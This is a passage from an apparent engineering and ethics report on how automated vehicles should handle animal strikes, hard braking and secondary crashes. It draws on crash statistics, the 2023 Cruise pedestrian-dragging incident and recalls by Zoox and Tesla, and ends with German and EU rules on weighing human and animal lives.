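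Weight is also part of the explanation. In Lithuania, the number of people hurt per injury crash rose almost linearly with the animal's body mass, from about one for a fox or a roe deer to 1.75 for a European bison. Crashes with horses and cattle hurt more people per injury crash than those with moose. A car should probably treat a horse like a moose, although neither the Maine nor the Lithuanian data give a reliable risk of death per horse strike. Designers can then define the dangerous class by size and height, which sensors can measure, so the software doesn't need to identify the species.

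### The evidence against "never swerve"

The calculation so far is incomplete because no data series gives the risk of death for all drivers who swerve. The injury data don't show whether swerving is worse either. Ann Dellinger, who worked on injury prevention at CDC, told reporters that half of the injured people in the 2001–02 survey had hit the animal and the other half had swerved to avoid it. The Bangor Daily News quoted her as saying, "We can't really say whether it's better to brake or better to swerve."

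*Patterns in deer-related traffic injuries over a decade* (Smoot, Zielinski and colleagues, 2010) reviewed 157 patients whom the Mayo Clinic in Minnesota treated after deer crashes between 1997 and 2006. For people in cars, the severity of injuries didn't depend on whether the driver had swerved or hit the deer, though the researchers had expected it to. Both groups had a median of 5 on the Injury Severity Score, where anything above 15 counts as severe. Motorcyclists had worse injuries. Their median was 16 if they swerved and 14 if they hit the deer, but the difference between those two groups wasn't statistically significant either. Riders who swerved did have worse spinal injuries, though there were only six of them.

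*A Comparison of the Outcomes of Swerving To Avoid Deer and Colliding* (Nagasawa, Omori and colleagues, 2018) found no significant difference in outcomes between seven patients on Japan's Izu peninsula who had swerved and six who had hit a deer. Two of those who swerved fell from motorcycles, and others hit a tree, a guardrail or an oncoming car, or went over a cliff. With only 13 patients, a difference would have had to be very large to be statistically significant.

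*Kangaroo-related motor vehicle collisions* (Abu-Zidan, Parmar and Rao, 2002) covers 46 patients who came to one Perth hospital over six years. Only 41.3% had hit a kangaroo directly, while 34.8% had hit something else and 32.6% had rolled over. These categories overlap, but the researchers concluded that most of the crashes happened as drivers tried to avoid a kangaroo. The injuries were mostly mild, and one patient died.

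Lithuanian police records look completely different:

| Injured people or crashes | Number | Share involving avoidance |
|---|---|---|
| CDC, emergency departments | 26,647 people a year | about 50% |
| Smoot and colleagues, cars | 85 people | 75% |
| Smoot and colleagues, motorcycles and off-road vehicles | 72 people | 8% |
| Nagasawa and colleagues | 13 people | 54% |
| Abu-Zidan, Parmar and Rao | 46 people | at most 59% |
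| Balčiauskas and colleagues, police records | about 360 crashes | about 1% |

Lithuanian police records show almost no swerving, probably because police file a crash as a wildlife accident only when the car has hit an animal, and put a driver who missed the animal and hit a tree under another heading. US fatal-crash coding has a similar gap. Hospitals find many more people who swerved because patients can tell doctors that they were avoiding an animal.

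### Why injured patients cannot settle the question

A designer comparing the two manoeuvres needs to know both how likely an injury is and how severe it would be. The hospital studies measure only severity, because everyone in them was injured. The equal scores at the Mayo Clinic mean that injured car drivers were hurt about as badly whether they swerved or hit a deer, but one manoeuvre could still be safer if it injures drivers less often.

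The patient counts can't show whether swerving is safer than hitting the deer, because Smoot and colleagues acknowledge that they don't know how many drivers swerved without getting hurt. At the Mayo Clinic, 64 of the patients from cars were hurt when the driver swerved and 21 when the car hit a deer, a ratio of about three to one. If local drivers swerved around deer as often as they hit them, swerving was about three times as likely to put somebody in the hospital. If they swerved three times as often, the risks were about equal, and if they swerved ten times as often, swerving was much safer.

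They nevertheless suspect that swerving works well on a motorcycle, because only six of the riders they treated had swerved, while 66 had hit a deer. By the same reasoning, swerving would be a poor choice in a car. But riders may have had less time to swerve, or been more reluctant to try. Hitting a deer is also much more likely to injure a motorcyclist than someone in a car. In Wisconsin in 2025, four people died in 223 motorcycle crashes with deer, about one death per 56 crashes. Most car drivers who hit a deer never need a trauma centre, which alone would make swerves look common among the car patients.

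Nagasawa and colleagues tried to find some of the drivers missing from their sample of 13 patients over five years by asking the local police, who knew of 40 deer-related car accidents without injuries in 2017 alone. The police count is a useful check on the sample, but it still leaves out everyone who swerved and got away safely.

Data from New Jersey, which Potter cites, come closer to measuring the risk. Drivers who hit a deer suffered injuries 4.5% of the time, compared with 27% for those who swerved and hit another vehicle or a fixed object. Potter describes this as roughly six times the rate, but the comparison leaves out every successful swerve. If only one swerve in six ended in a crash, the overall injury rate for swerving would also be 4.5%:

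27% × 1/6 = 4.5%

Swerving around a deer would therefore injure fewer drivers than hitting it if fewer than about one in six swerves ended in a crash. If the police hear about only half of deer strikes, and the rest are harmless, the threshold falls to one in twelve. A startled driver on a tree-lined road may well crash more often than that, but a computer that swerves only into a clear lane should crash much less often.

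Swerving to avoid a moose could be worthwhile even when the chance of crashing is high. In Maine, 38% of car drivers who hit a moose were injured, compared with 27% of drivers in New Jersey who swerved and crashed. The two percentages aren't strictly comparable because the states have different roads and vehicles, but they suggest that a rule derived from deer crashes could be wrong for moose.

### What drivers are told and what insurers pay for

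Official advice in the United States is mostly to hit a deer rather than swerve. Wisconsin DOT advises drivers who can't avoid a collision to brake firmly and stay in their lane, because a sudden swerve can end in a worse crash with another vehicle, a tree or a utility pole. AAA South Jersey's *Steering clear of animal collisions* gives the same advice for the same reason, and State Farm says "Don't swerve".

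They agree less about braking. *Oh deer! It's mating season, and drivers should be alert*, from Virginia's transport department (VDOT), tells drivers to brake gradually and not to swerve "aggressively". State Farm recommends braking hard only if nobody is behind. This condition is sensible, but a person who has just seen a deer may not have time to check the mirror. A self-driving car that already tracks the vehicle behind it can apply the condition without delay.

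Advice for human drivers has to be short enough to remember in an emergency. "Don't swerve" is a good rule for someone who can't tell whether the next lane is clear. It prevents the worst swerves but also forbids some good ones. Potter notes that the guidance is meant for deer-sized animals and doesn't automatically apply to moose, elk or bison.

According to Consumer Reports, comprehensive car insurance covers animal strikes but usually not crashes after a swerve. A driver with comprehensive but no collision cover would therefore have a financial reason to hit an animal of any size rather than swerve. For a driver without comprehensive cover, the strike itself can be expensive. Insurance Business' *Animal strikes make up most comprehensive losses in these states* puts the average claim in high-risk areas at $5,620 in 2024.

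These insurance categories determine who pays for the damage, so a designer shouldn't treat them as evidence about whether swerving is safer. Insurance data are more useful for deciding when a car should slow down. HLDI's *Losses due to animal strikes*, a study of claims from 2014 to 2023, found that drivers were more than three times as likely to make an animal claim in November as in August. Deer crashes in Maine also peak in November, but moose crashes there peak in June, and 78% of the moose crashes in the 2000–04 data happened between 6 p.m. and 6 a.m. A car that slows down when and where animal crashes are most common will less often have to choose between hitting an animal and swerving.

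### A decision table

To choose between hitting and avoiding an animal, a designer still needs some estimate of how deadly a failed swerve is. The best available figure comes from the AAA Foundation's debris study, which estimated 6.1 deaths per 1,000 crashes after drivers avoided an object in the road. If a failed swerve around an animal is about as deadly, the share of swerves that can end in a crash before swerving becomes the worse choice is:

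deer: (1/10,000) ÷ 0.0061 ≈ 1 in 60

moose: between (1/500) ÷ 0.0061 ≈ 1 in 3 and (1/240) ÷ 0.0061 ≈ 2 in 3

This helps most when there is no clear path. Far more than one swerve in 60 would then end in a crash, so the car should hit the deer. Whether to hit a moose is much less certain, because the strike might be at least as deadly as a swerve that usually ends in a crash.

In the table, "low speed" means slow enough that the car can stop within the distance it would need to steer around the animal. A "clear path" is a paved path that meets the conditions for a defensible swerve. A recommendation is marked "data" if it would hold under any plausible estimate of the missing risks, and "judgement" if it might not.

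| Animal | Low speed | High speed, clear path | High speed, no clear path |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small, such as a raccoon or turkey | Stay in lane and brake as hard as following traffic safely allows. **Judgement** | Stay in lane and brake as hard as following traffic safely allows. **Judgement** | Stay in lane and accept the strike if necessary. **Data** |
| Deer-sized | Brake hard in lane. **Data** | Brake hard in lane, and steer around only if tests show a risk of death well below 1 in 10,000. **Judgement** | Brake hard and hit the deer if necessary. **Data** |
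| Moose-sized, including horses and cattle | Brake hard in lane. **Judgement** | Brake hard and steer around. **Data for the danger of the strike, judgement for the safety of the swerve** | Brake as hard as possible and stay in lane. **Judgement** |

The data for small animals cover only harm to the people in the car, so they can't show how much risk a driver should accept to save a raccoon. Maine recorded no deaths in 243 turkey crashes or 813 crashes with miscellaneous other animals in 2020–24. About 6.6% of the turkey crashes injured somebody, twice the rate for deer, but this is probably because few drivers report hitting a turkey unless something serious happens.

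A self-driving car may also be unsure which row applies. On a dark road, its software might put the chance that a large shape is a moose at 20% and the chance that it is a deer at 80%. Using the lower estimate for moose, the break-even risk is:

(0.20 × 1/500) + (0.80 × 1/10,000) ≈ 1 in 2,100

The car can therefore accept almost five times as much risk in a swerve as it could if the animal were definitely a deer. If the software instead treated the animal as whichever species was more likely, the car would hit some moose it should have steered around.

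## Secondary crashes

A *secondary crash* is a collision, rollover or road departure that follows a first impact or an evasive manoeuvre. On the dark country road, a car that follows the decision table will brake hard and hit the deer. It may then have a broken windscreen and damaged sensors, with a truck close behind and trees to one side. A specification that ends at the first impact doesn't cover secondary crashes, although they cause a large share of the deaths in crashes that begin with an animal.

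### How people die after hitting an animal

Williams and Wells (2005), in *Characteristics of vehicle-animal crashes in which vehicle occupants are killed*, reviewed police reports on 147 fatal animal crashes in nine US states. Most of the deaths resulted from a later collision with another vehicle or an object, not from contact with the animal. Four fifths of the crashes involved only one vehicle. Typically a motorcyclist hit an animal and came off, or a car hit one and ran off the road. In some of the other crashes, the first vehicle threw a deer through the windscreen of an oncoming car. A planner that considers only its own passengers would ignore the risk to people in the oncoming car, who had no part in the decision to hit the deer.

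Of the people who died in cars and other enclosed vehicles, 60% weren't wearing seat belts, and 65% of the motorcyclists who died weren't wearing helmets. Williams and Wells think that many of them would have survived if they had been. Estimating how much a belt helps also requires knowing how many people in similar crashes wore one. If a quarter were unbelted, for example, their risk of death would have been 4.5 times that of the others. A robotaxi operator can act on this without new rules for swerving, by not letting the car set off until its passengers have buckled up.

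Later collisions account for a smaller share of deaths in recent national figures. In the 2024 data from IIHS, the most harmful event was something other than the animal for only 37% of the 210 deaths. Part of the difference may come from how people classify motorcycle crashes. When a rider hits a deer and dies on landing, one analyst may record the deer as the most harmful event and another the road. Motorcyclists make up nearly half of recent deaths in animal crashes, and reclassifying 29 deaths would turn the 37% into a majority. Insurance Journal reported that only a third of the crashes in the 2005 study involved a later collision with a fixed object or a rollover, so the majority in that study must also include other kinds of later impact.

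Some of the difference could also be real. Few cars had stability control in 2000–02, so a driver who hit a deer then was probably more likely to lose control afterwards. Nine states may also not represent the whole country. But even by the lower figure, more than a third of these deaths involve an event more harmful than hitting the animal.

### Being hit from behind

Hard braking reduces the speed of the first impact, but it also gives the driver behind less time to react. Early records from California seemed to show that automated cars were hit from behind unusually often. *Comparison of Automated Vehicle Struck-from-Behind Crash Rates with National Rates* (Goodall, 2021) notes that another vehicle hit them from behind in 73% of their crashes in autonomous mode. Rear-end collisions make up only about a third of all US crashes.

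However, a high share doesn't necessarily mean a high rate. A car that rarely causes crashes will mostly have crashes that other people cause. In *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) compared driverless Waymo cars with human drivers in the same areas from 2021 to 2024. They read Waymo's crash reports and judged which crashes a reasonable person would have reported to the police. Per mile, Waymo's cars crashed 68% less often than human drivers and were hit from behind 40% less often. Being hit from behind therefore made up nearly twice as large a share of Waymo's crashes as of human drivers'.

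This is good evidence that a driverless car can brake without causing more rear-end crashes. However, it depends on the researchers' judgement of each report and doesn't cover freeways, where a rear-end crash could be much more serious.

Those rates also cover all driving, and a designer needs the risk from one episode of hard braking. NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2024), which closed an investigation of Cruise, a robotaxi company owned mostly by General Motors, gives a rough idea. It lists 7,632 times that Cruise's software braked hard and 10 crashes to which its cars contributed, or about one crash per 760 events. The total includes justified braking as well as braking on empty roads, so the risk with a vehicle close behind must be higher.

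Four of the ten crashes injured somebody, and all four involved a vulnerable road user, a category that includes pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists. In August 2024 Cruise recalled its software because its cars could brake unexpectedly when the software misjudged the path of somebody following closely. That closeness could make the sensors less precise.

Two crashes in April 2024 show how such false alarms happen. Zoox, another robotaxi company, reported that one of its test cars in Las Vegas braked unnecessarily hard for a cyclist beside it, and a motorcyclist trying to overtake hit the car from behind. Four days later in San Francisco, a motorcyclist riding between lanes came up quickly behind another Zoox car. The software wrongly predicted a collision, apparently with the motorcycle, and braked into its path. NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2025) attributes four collisions in all partly to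 Zoox's braking. Each involved a vulnerable road user, and three resulted in injuries. Zoox had argued that the problem was too rare and too mild to count as a defect, but recalled the software in March 2025.

Tesla owners reported far more false braking, but with much less harm. NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2026) covers about 25,900 incidents in 695,000 cars and identifies no collisions. The cars typically lost 10 to 20 mph over one to three seconds, which could range from gentle braking to one second of nearly full braking. They didn't stop or leave their lanes, and drivers usually pressed the accelerator to override the braking. NHTSA closed the case in June 2026 without requiring action.

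A driverless car has nobody to press the accelerator, so its designers can't assume that its false alarms will be as harmless. They can still keep the braking brief, which is probably the feature that mattered most. A car that is unsure whether there is an obstacle can start braking while it gathers more data, then release the brakes if the obstacle turns out to be a shadow.

### Leaving the road or stopping in a lane

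Hitting an animal may be only the first and mildest part of a crash. The table gives a rough idea of how much worse hitting a tree or another vehicle can be, using rural Texas crashes from TxDOT's *First Harmful Event of Crashes and Injuries by Severity 2024*.

| First harmful event, rural Texas | Crashes | Fatal crashes | Share fatal | Share with a suspected serious injury as the worst outcome |
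|---|---|---|---|---|
| Animal | 5,565 | 17 | 1 in 330 | 1.5% |
| Fixed object | 31,637 | 462 | 1 in 68 | 5.0% |
| Moving vehicle | 98,896 | 862 | 1 in 115 | 3.0% |

A reported crash with a fixed object was almost five times as likely to kill somebody as one with an animal. A designer can use that ratio as a rough weight for leaving the road, but not the rates themselves, because many drivers who hit trees are drunk or speeding, and a car that has already braked for a deer would hit the tree more slowly. The death rate for animal crashes is also far above the 1 in 10,000 for deer in the previous section, because it includes motorcycles and every kind of animal and leaves out unreported strikes.

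Trees account for 43% of US deaths in fixed-object crashes, and IIHS also found that 13% of the car occupants who died were thrown completely out of the vehicle, so the belt rule helps here too. The other precaution is to keep steering. A car that hits a deer in its lane should continue to brake and follow the lane, so it can't rely on a single front camera that the deer may have smashed.

If the car stays in its lane, it may stop there, and other drivers could hit it. In its investigation of Cruise, NHTSA also looked at cars that had stopped and couldn't continue, and found that none of these incidents had led to a crash or an injury. It concluded that the danger depended heavily on where the car stopped and whether other drivers could see it, which hazard lights help them do. NHTSA gives no total for these incidents, so designers can't calculate a rate from them. They also shouldn't assume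 that a stopped car is as safe on an unlit 55 mph road as on a city street.

Cruise's software made its cars try to pull over after many collisions, and in October 2023 a car did this with a woman trapped under it. A designer might reasonably make pulling over the standard response to a crash, since it is sensible after hitting a deer. Insurance Journal advises drivers who have hit an animal to turn on their flashers and move to the shoulder.

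### The Cruise collision in San Francisco

Cruise (2024) released two reports it had commissioned on the collision. The law firm Quinn Emanuel examined how Cruise had dealt with regulators, and the engineering consultancy Exponent examined the technical causes. Koopman (2024) combined their timelines in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* and drew safety lessons, which neither firm had tried to do.

At 9:29 p.m. on 2 October 2023, an empty Cruise car and a human-driven Nissan were waiting side by side at a red light in San Francisco. After the light turned green, a pedestrian started to cross the far side of the intersection against the signal. She crossed the Cruise car's lane, then stopped in front of the Nissan because oncoming traffic blocked her way.

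| Seconds before or after the Cruise car hit her | What happened |
|---|---|
| −7.9 | She steps into the crosswalk. The Cruise car is doing about 5.5 mph and speeding up. |
| −2.9 | The Nissan hits her at 21.7 mph without braking. |
| −0.78 | She lands in the Cruise car's lane. |
| −0.25 | The Cruise car, now doing 19.1 mph, starts to brake and steer right. |
| 0 | The Cruise car hits her at 18.6 mph. |
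| +0.23 | Its left front wheel runs over her. |
| +1.78 | It stops. |
| +1.83 | It starts to pull over, with her underneath. |
| +8.8 | It stops for good, after dragging her about 20 feet at up to 7.7 mph. |

The software accurately tracked both the pedestrian and the Nissan before they collided, and the paths it predicted for them were consistent with a collision. But the planner checked only whether either of them would get in the Cruise car's way, not whether they might hit each other or where she might end up if they did. After the Nissan hit her, the software could track her only intermittently. The car finally braked because the software detected something occupying the road ahead.

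Exponent concluded that a reasonable human driver probably wouldn't have avoided her either. It calculated that the car could have avoided her completely by braking 0.78 seconds before the impact, just as she landed in its lane. Oddly, it added that the collision might have been unavoidable even if the car had reacted to the Nissan hitting her two seconds earlier. Koopman objects that the car more than doubled its speed while she was crossing its lane, although California law requires drivers to slow down for a pedestrian in a crosswalk.

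The decision to pull over was a separate mistake. Cruise's software chose what to do after a collision based on what the car had hit, where the impact was and how severe it seemed. It used tracking data from just before the impact to find the location. By then the pedestrian was so low and close that the lidar could detect only one raised leg, which was bent towards the next lane, so the software placed her at the side of the car. It would have made an emergency stop after a frontal impact, but it treated this as a side impact and tried to stop in the outermost lane, away from traffic.

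The car was already in the outermost lane, but its map had the edge of that lane mislabelled, so the software didn't accept it as a suitable place to stop. A side camera showed the woman's legs throughout, but the software detected them only briefly and never identified or tracked them. The car stopped after 20 feet only because her body was holding back its wheels, which made one wheel turn a different amount from the others, and the software treated this as a fault. According to Koopman, the car might otherwise have dragged her for up to 100 feet.

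Better pedestrian recognition alone would not have prevented the dragging. When responding to a crash, the software already treated every object that wasn't a vehicle as a person. But it wrongly placed the person at the side of the car, and its rule for that case allowed the car to move. Exponent found no hardware failure or software fault that could have contributed. Apart from the error in the map, the system did what its designers had specified for the situation it wrongly detected.

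Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023) covered all 950 of the company's driverless systems. Cruise updated the software that detects collisions and chooses the response, and reported that the new version would have kept the car stationary on 2 October. Cruise didn't explain the new rule in the filing. It estimated that the old software could produce another collision with a risk of serious injury once every 10 million to 100 million miles.

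California suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October, alleging in part that the company hadn't disclosed the dragging at its first meeting with regulators. Quinn Emanuel found that Cruise had tried to show regulators the full video but hadn't pointed out the dragging, and that poor internet connections had probably prevented some of them from seeing the video properly.

### When a car should move again

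Pulling over clears the lane, which makes it a reasonable default for the crashes designers usually have in mind, such as two cars scraping each other. But it doesn't reduce the risk to somebody under the car. Engineers call the resulting stop a "minimal risk condition", though Koopman points out that the term means only a stable stop that should reduce the risk of a crash. He also suspects that San Francisco's complaints about robotaxis blocking traffic influenced Cruise's design.

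An exception for a person under the car wouldn't have helped Cruise, because the software didn't detect that the woman was there. The default has to be safe even when the software is wrong. On a city street, a car that stays still unnecessarily will usually just block a lane for a while, but one that moves may drag somebody. After hitting anything that could be a person, the car should therefore stay where it is unless it can establish where that person is.

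Koopman recommends this, along with a brief wait for a remote worker to assess the scene. In San Francisco the wait would have been short, since Cruise's remote staff connected to the car within about five seconds, but by then the car was already pulling over. Koopman also found no sign in the reports that Cruise called the emergency services, and notes that it was lucky a bystander did. A specification for what happens after a crash should therefore include what the remote staff must do.

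Some Cruise employees called the sequence of events an "insane hypothetical". No designer can list every way somebody might end up under or against a car. Within two years, in May 2025, an e-scooter rider hit a stationary Zoox robotaxi in San Francisco and fell beside it. The robotaxi then began to move but didn't touch the rider. Zoox's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E037* (2025) explains that a stopped or barely moving car could lose track of somebody lying beside it. Zoox suspended driverless operations and updated the software in all 270 vehicles.

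Staying still can also be wrong, for example if the car has stopped on a railway crossing or caught fire. Designers should write down these exceptions and require stronger evidence for moving than for staying. On an unlit fast road, where a stopped car could easily cause another crash, the car might need to move a short distance even if it can't reach remote staff, but it should first have to confirm that nobody is under or against it.

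### Adding later crashes to the sum

To include secondary crashes in the expected harm of an action, the designer adds them to each possible first outcome:

expected harm = sum of P(first outcome) × [severity of first outcome + sum of P(later crash | first outcome) × severity of later crash]

The vertical bar means "given". In the later crash, the car might be hit from behind, leave the road, be hit after it has stopped or injure someone when it moves again. The first outcomes have to include "no impact", because a car that brakes for a shadow can still cause a crash behind it. The severities should include harm to people in other vehicles.

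Suppose a car is traveling at 25 m/s (56 mph) when a deer appears 30 m ahead, and another car is following 20 m behind. As in the earlier examples, the first car will hit the deer at about 12 m/s with full braking, or nearly 20 m/s with moderate braking (4 m/s²).

The driver behind takes 1.5 seconds to react and then brakes fully. If the first car also brakes fully until it stops, both cars travel the same distance while braking, so the second driver needs a gap equal to the distance covered while reacting, 25 × 1.5 = 37.5 m. With a gap of only 20 m, the second car will hit the first. If the first car brakes moderately, the second driver can brake harder to make up for the delay, and a gap of about 9 m is enough.

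The risk of death from hitting a deer, as estimated in the previous section, is about 1 in 10,000, or 100 per million strikes. If that is the risk at 56 mph and it falls in proportion to kinetic energy, it drops to about 25 per million with full braking and 62 per million with moderate braking. The other inputs are invented: one in 1,000 rear-end crashes kills somebody, and because drivers' reactions vary, the chance of a rear-end crash is 50% with full braking and 2% with moderate braking.

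| Expected deaths per million encounters | Nobody behind | Car 20 m behind |
|---|---|---|
| Full braking | 25 | 25 + 500 = 525 |
| Moderate braking | 62 | 62 + 20 = 82 |

When a self-driving car encounters a deer, it should brake fully if no car is behind it and moderately if one is. Full braking saves only 37 lives per million such encounters, so it stops being worthwhile once it raises the chance of a rear-end crash by about four percentage points.

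The result is different for a moose. If the risk of death is 1 in 500 per strike, full braking would prevent about 740 deaths per million encounters and cause 480 in rear-end crashes, so the car should brake fully despite the car behind it. The case for full braking is stronger if there may be a person ahead. If a pedestrian's risk of death is 10% at the lower speed and 50% at the higher one, full braking would prevent about 4,000 deaths per million encounters even when the software estimates only a 1% chance that the shape is a person. A well-designed car will therefore sometimes brake hard when no one is there. But if a motorcyclist is following, a rear-end crash is much more likely to kill, and the designer should repeat the calculation with a higher risk of death for rear-end crashes.

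For the deer, the car has a third option, to brake fully until it hits the animal and then release the brakes. The second driver then needs a gap of only about 19 m, just under the 20 m available. This option requires certainty that the car has hit a deer, because rolling on after hitting a person could drag them under the car.

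## Weighing harms that crash data cannot price

The calculations for the deer and the moose counted every human death equally and gave the animal no value. A designer who knew every probability exactly would still have to decide how much risk to people is acceptable to save an animal, how to divide risk between people inside and outside the car, and whether the number of people at risk, their age or their fault should count.

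### How much risk to take for an animal

Germany has given the fullest official answer. *Ethics Commission Automated and Connected Driving* (2017) sets out 20 rules that a panel of 14 lawyers, philosophers, engineers, industry executives and others wrote for the transport minister. Rule 7 gives human life top priority, so a car must accept harm to animals or property if this prevents injury to a person. The panel also thought that animals deserve protection because they are sentient. If nobody can get hurt, sparing a "highly developed" animal should come before avoiding ordinary property damage, so a car should scrape a fence to save a dog.

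This ranking of people, then animals, then property is easy to apply when the outcomes are certain, but almost any manoeuvre carries some risk to a person. Braking hard for a dog slightly raises the chance that a car behind will hit the self-driving car, so a strict reading of rule 7 would forbid it whenever another car is following. The panel probably didn't intend that. Somebody has to decide how small a risk to people the car may ignore, and the rules don't give a figure.

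Another approach is to give the animal a value and see what it implies. If an animal counts as some fraction of a person, the extra risk of killing somebody that the car may take to save it is:

extra risk = animal's value as a fraction of a person × reduction in the animal's chance of death

In the invented deer example, swerving reduced the chance of a strike by 60 percentage points. If every strike kills the deer, valuing a deer at 1/500 of a person justifies an extra risk of about 1 in 830, and valuing it at 1/100,000 justifies about 1 in 170,000. A strike's danger to people already justifies a risk of about 1 in 17,000 (60% of 1 in 10,000). The deer's own value therefore hardly matters at 1/100,000 of a person, but matters as much as the human danger at 1/10,000. A designer only needs to judge whether a deer's value is well below 1/10,000 of a person.

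The best argument for placing a low value on an animal's life is that a robotaxi that swerves to avoid one endangers its passenger and perhaps an oncoming driver, neither of whom agreed to the risk. A human driver who swerves for a dog mostly endangers people who are in the car by choice, and may be willing to accept that. Someone who thinks animal lives matter a great deal can reply that a deer didn't agree to the danger from traffic either. That reply supports slower driving at dusk more clearly than swerving, since slowing down protects both the deer and the people.

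### Money as a common scale

Economists compare different kinds of harm by giving each a value in money. The *value of a statistical life* is the total that people would pay for small reductions in risk that together prevent one expected death. If 100,000 people would each pay $94 to lower their risk of death by 1 in 100,000, the value is $9.4 million. Goodall quotes that figure from the US Department of Transportation's 2015 guidance. The department has since raised it to $13.2 million for 2023, and uses the same figure regardless of the age or income of the people at risk.

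The 2015 guidance also valued travel time at $13.30 per person per hour. By its figures, one death is as bad as about 707,000 hours (81 years) of delay, and a car should delay its passenger by ten seconds to avoid any risk of death greater than about 1 in 250 million.

A designer can use such prices to check a planner's numbers. In the Google patent's table of risks, hitting a pedestrian counted 2,000 times as much as being in the wrong lane for a turn. If missing the turn delays one passenger by two minutes, a loss of about 44 cents, then a death is 21 million times as important at the official prices. Not every pedestrian who is hit dies, but the patent's illustrative number for the turn is still hundreds or thousands of times too high relative to its number for hitting a pedestrian.

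Pricing harms in money works less well when the car itself may be damaged. At $9.4 million per life, the average $5,620 insurance claim for an animal strike equals a 1 in 1,700 risk of killing somebody. A planner that added repair bills to human harm at this rate would accept a swerve around a deer even if it put people in far more danger than hitting the animal. Rule 7 forbids this trade, and most people would probably agree with the rule.

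Goodall points out that the department's value is meant for preventing anticipated deaths and doesn't permit anyone to pay $9.4 million to kill someone. People don't use it to decide whether to rescue trapped miners either. He suggests that the value of a life should rise steeply as death becomes more likely. Exposing 1,000 people to a 1 in 1,000 risk of death would then be better than killing one person for certain, although the expected number of deaths is the same. This fits how most people think about rescue, but the designer must also choose how steeply the value rises. The official figure is therefore more useful for setting speeds and following distances than for choosing between two people in the last second before a crash.

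### People inside the car and people outside

A Mercedes representative once announced that the company's self-driving cars would prioritize their occupants' safety over that of others, such as pedestrians. *How to Regulate Moral Dilemmas Involving Self-Driving Cars* (Kirchmair, 2023) describes Germany's response, a provision in a 2022 decree known as the "Mercedes rule". Under this rule, a car that can protect its occupants only by endangering others must not give the others' protection lower priority.

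Similarly, under the European Commission's rules for approving fully automated vehicles, protection of people outside the vehicle "shall not be subordinated to the protection of human life inside". If there is an "unavoidable alternative risk to human life", the driving system "shall not provide for any weighting on the basis of personal characteristics of humans". Under a third, weaker provision, the "vulnerability of road users involved should be taken into account". The list of objects that the system might have to detect, which isn't meant to be complete, includes wheelchair users and lost cargo but no animals. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) added requirements for automated valet parking but left these provisions unchanged.

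A planner that gives everyone equal weight satisfies the rule about occupants. One that gives people outside the car more weight apparently does too, because the rule only forbids favoring occupants. The German Ethics Commission went further in one respect, holding that people involved in creating a traffic risk must not sacrifice people who aren't, though it didn't require occupants to sacrifice themselves.

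The difference matters in a case from *All things equal* (Milford, Malgir and colleagues, 2025). A boulder falls in front of a car, which can hit it and kill the occupant or swerve onto the pavement and kill a pedestrian. If everyone is weighted equally and the car has one occupant, neither choice is better. With two occupants, the car should swerve, but the German panel's rule still forbids it. Kirchmair notes that the German legislature left this part of the rule out of its 2021 act on autonomous driving, and the EU provisions on unavoidable risk don't include it either.

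The pedestrian has a good claim to protection because they gained nothing from the trip and had no say in it. But a robotaxi passenger doesn't drive, choose the lane or write the software, and is hardly more responsible for the boulder than the pedestrian is. The rule protecting uninvolved people is also hard to apply on the road, where cyclists and other drivers are involved in traffic too. It works best as a ban on driving onto pavements where people are walking, which a designer might want anyway because the car can't be sure who is there.

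In surveys about certain death, people approved of cars that sacrificed their passengers but didn't want to buy them, which made the public look selfish. Krügel and Uhl asked about risk instead, using an interactive picture of the road in a representative German survey to find out how people thought an automated car should drive in ordinary traffic. Participants did more than try to avoid collisions, and they were willing to take some risk themselves to benefit other road users. The two findings are compatible, because accepting a slightly higher risk is a much smaller sacrifice than accepting death. The finding about risk is more relevant to a designer deciding how much room a car should give a cyclist.

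### Age and other personal features

Rule 9 of the German code prohibits distinctions based on age, gender, or physical or mental constitution, and the 2021 act and the EU rules also exclude personal characteristics. These rules conflict with the preference for saving the young in the Moral Machine survey. The argument for overruling such a majority is based on human rights. Article 2 of the European Convention on Human Rights protects everyone's right to life, and Article 14 prohibits discrimination in how states secure the Convention's rights. A country whose cars always hit the old person, or always hit the child, would be giving that group less protection, however many people had voted for it.

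A majority vote wouldn't necessarily protect the manufacturer in court either. In *Healthcare at Home v The Common Services Agency*, the UK Supreme Court held that witnesses can't establish how a reasonable person would have acted, because that is a legal standard for the court to apply. If a company cited a survey to defend a crash, a court might reject it for the same reason.

The human-rights argument is persuasive about age and sex. Iagnemma considers it common sense that cars shouldn't distinguish between people on those grounds, and says nobody needs a trolley problem to reach that conclusion. But the argument doesn't rule out using public opinion on other questions. A government can ask people how much delay they would accept for safer streets without ranking anyone's life.

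It is less clear whether software should use age to predict injury. Goodall cites research in which a 70-year-old was three times as likely to die in a crash as a 20-year-old. Software that used age only to predict harm would therefore tend to protect the older person, while software that followed the Moral Machine would protect the younger one. The safest reading of the ban excludes both uses of age. But the EU rules also call for designers to consider vulnerability, and a frail pedestrian is more vulnerable than a fit one. Designers can avoid most of this conflict by considering only the type of road user, such as a pedestrian or a truck driver.

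Giving everyone's injuries equal weight doesn't guarantee them equal protection. Hölzer (2025), in *Enter Technico*, notes that current systems can't reliably detect anyone's age, sex or social status, but that children are harder to detect because they are small. Training data may also contain too few examples of some groups. A car could follow the rule on personal characteristics and still hit more children, so its designers have to measure how well it detects each group, even though the planner must ignore the differences between them.

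### Numbers

The German panel couldn't agree on whether a car should save the larger group. Rule 9 forbids "offsetting" victims against one another but allows general programming that reduces the number of injuries. The panel compared such programming with compulsory vaccination, which harms a few people but is in everyone's interest beforehand because nobody knows who will be harmed. It refused to conclude that a car may sacrifice one person to save several, but said the answer might be different if all of these people, including the one sacrificed, were already in danger. It recommended more research.

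These positions conflict less than they seem to. If a car will hit one of two groups whatever it does, both groups are already in danger, and hitting the smaller one is close to reducing injuries in general. But if the car swerves into somebody who was safe, it uses that person to save the others. Still, the vaccination argument works only if the rule lowers everybody's risk, and a policy of saving the larger group might raise the risk for people who usually walk alone.

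The 2021 act contains neither the ban on offsetting nor a duty to save the greater number. Most German legal scholars think the constitution's guarantee of human dignity forbids offsetting. Kirchmair replies that the European Convention has no such prohibition and that a state's duty to protect life may even favour saving more people. He also distinguishes comparing probabilities of harm, as a planner does, from deciding to kill particular people, as in shooting down a hijacked plane.

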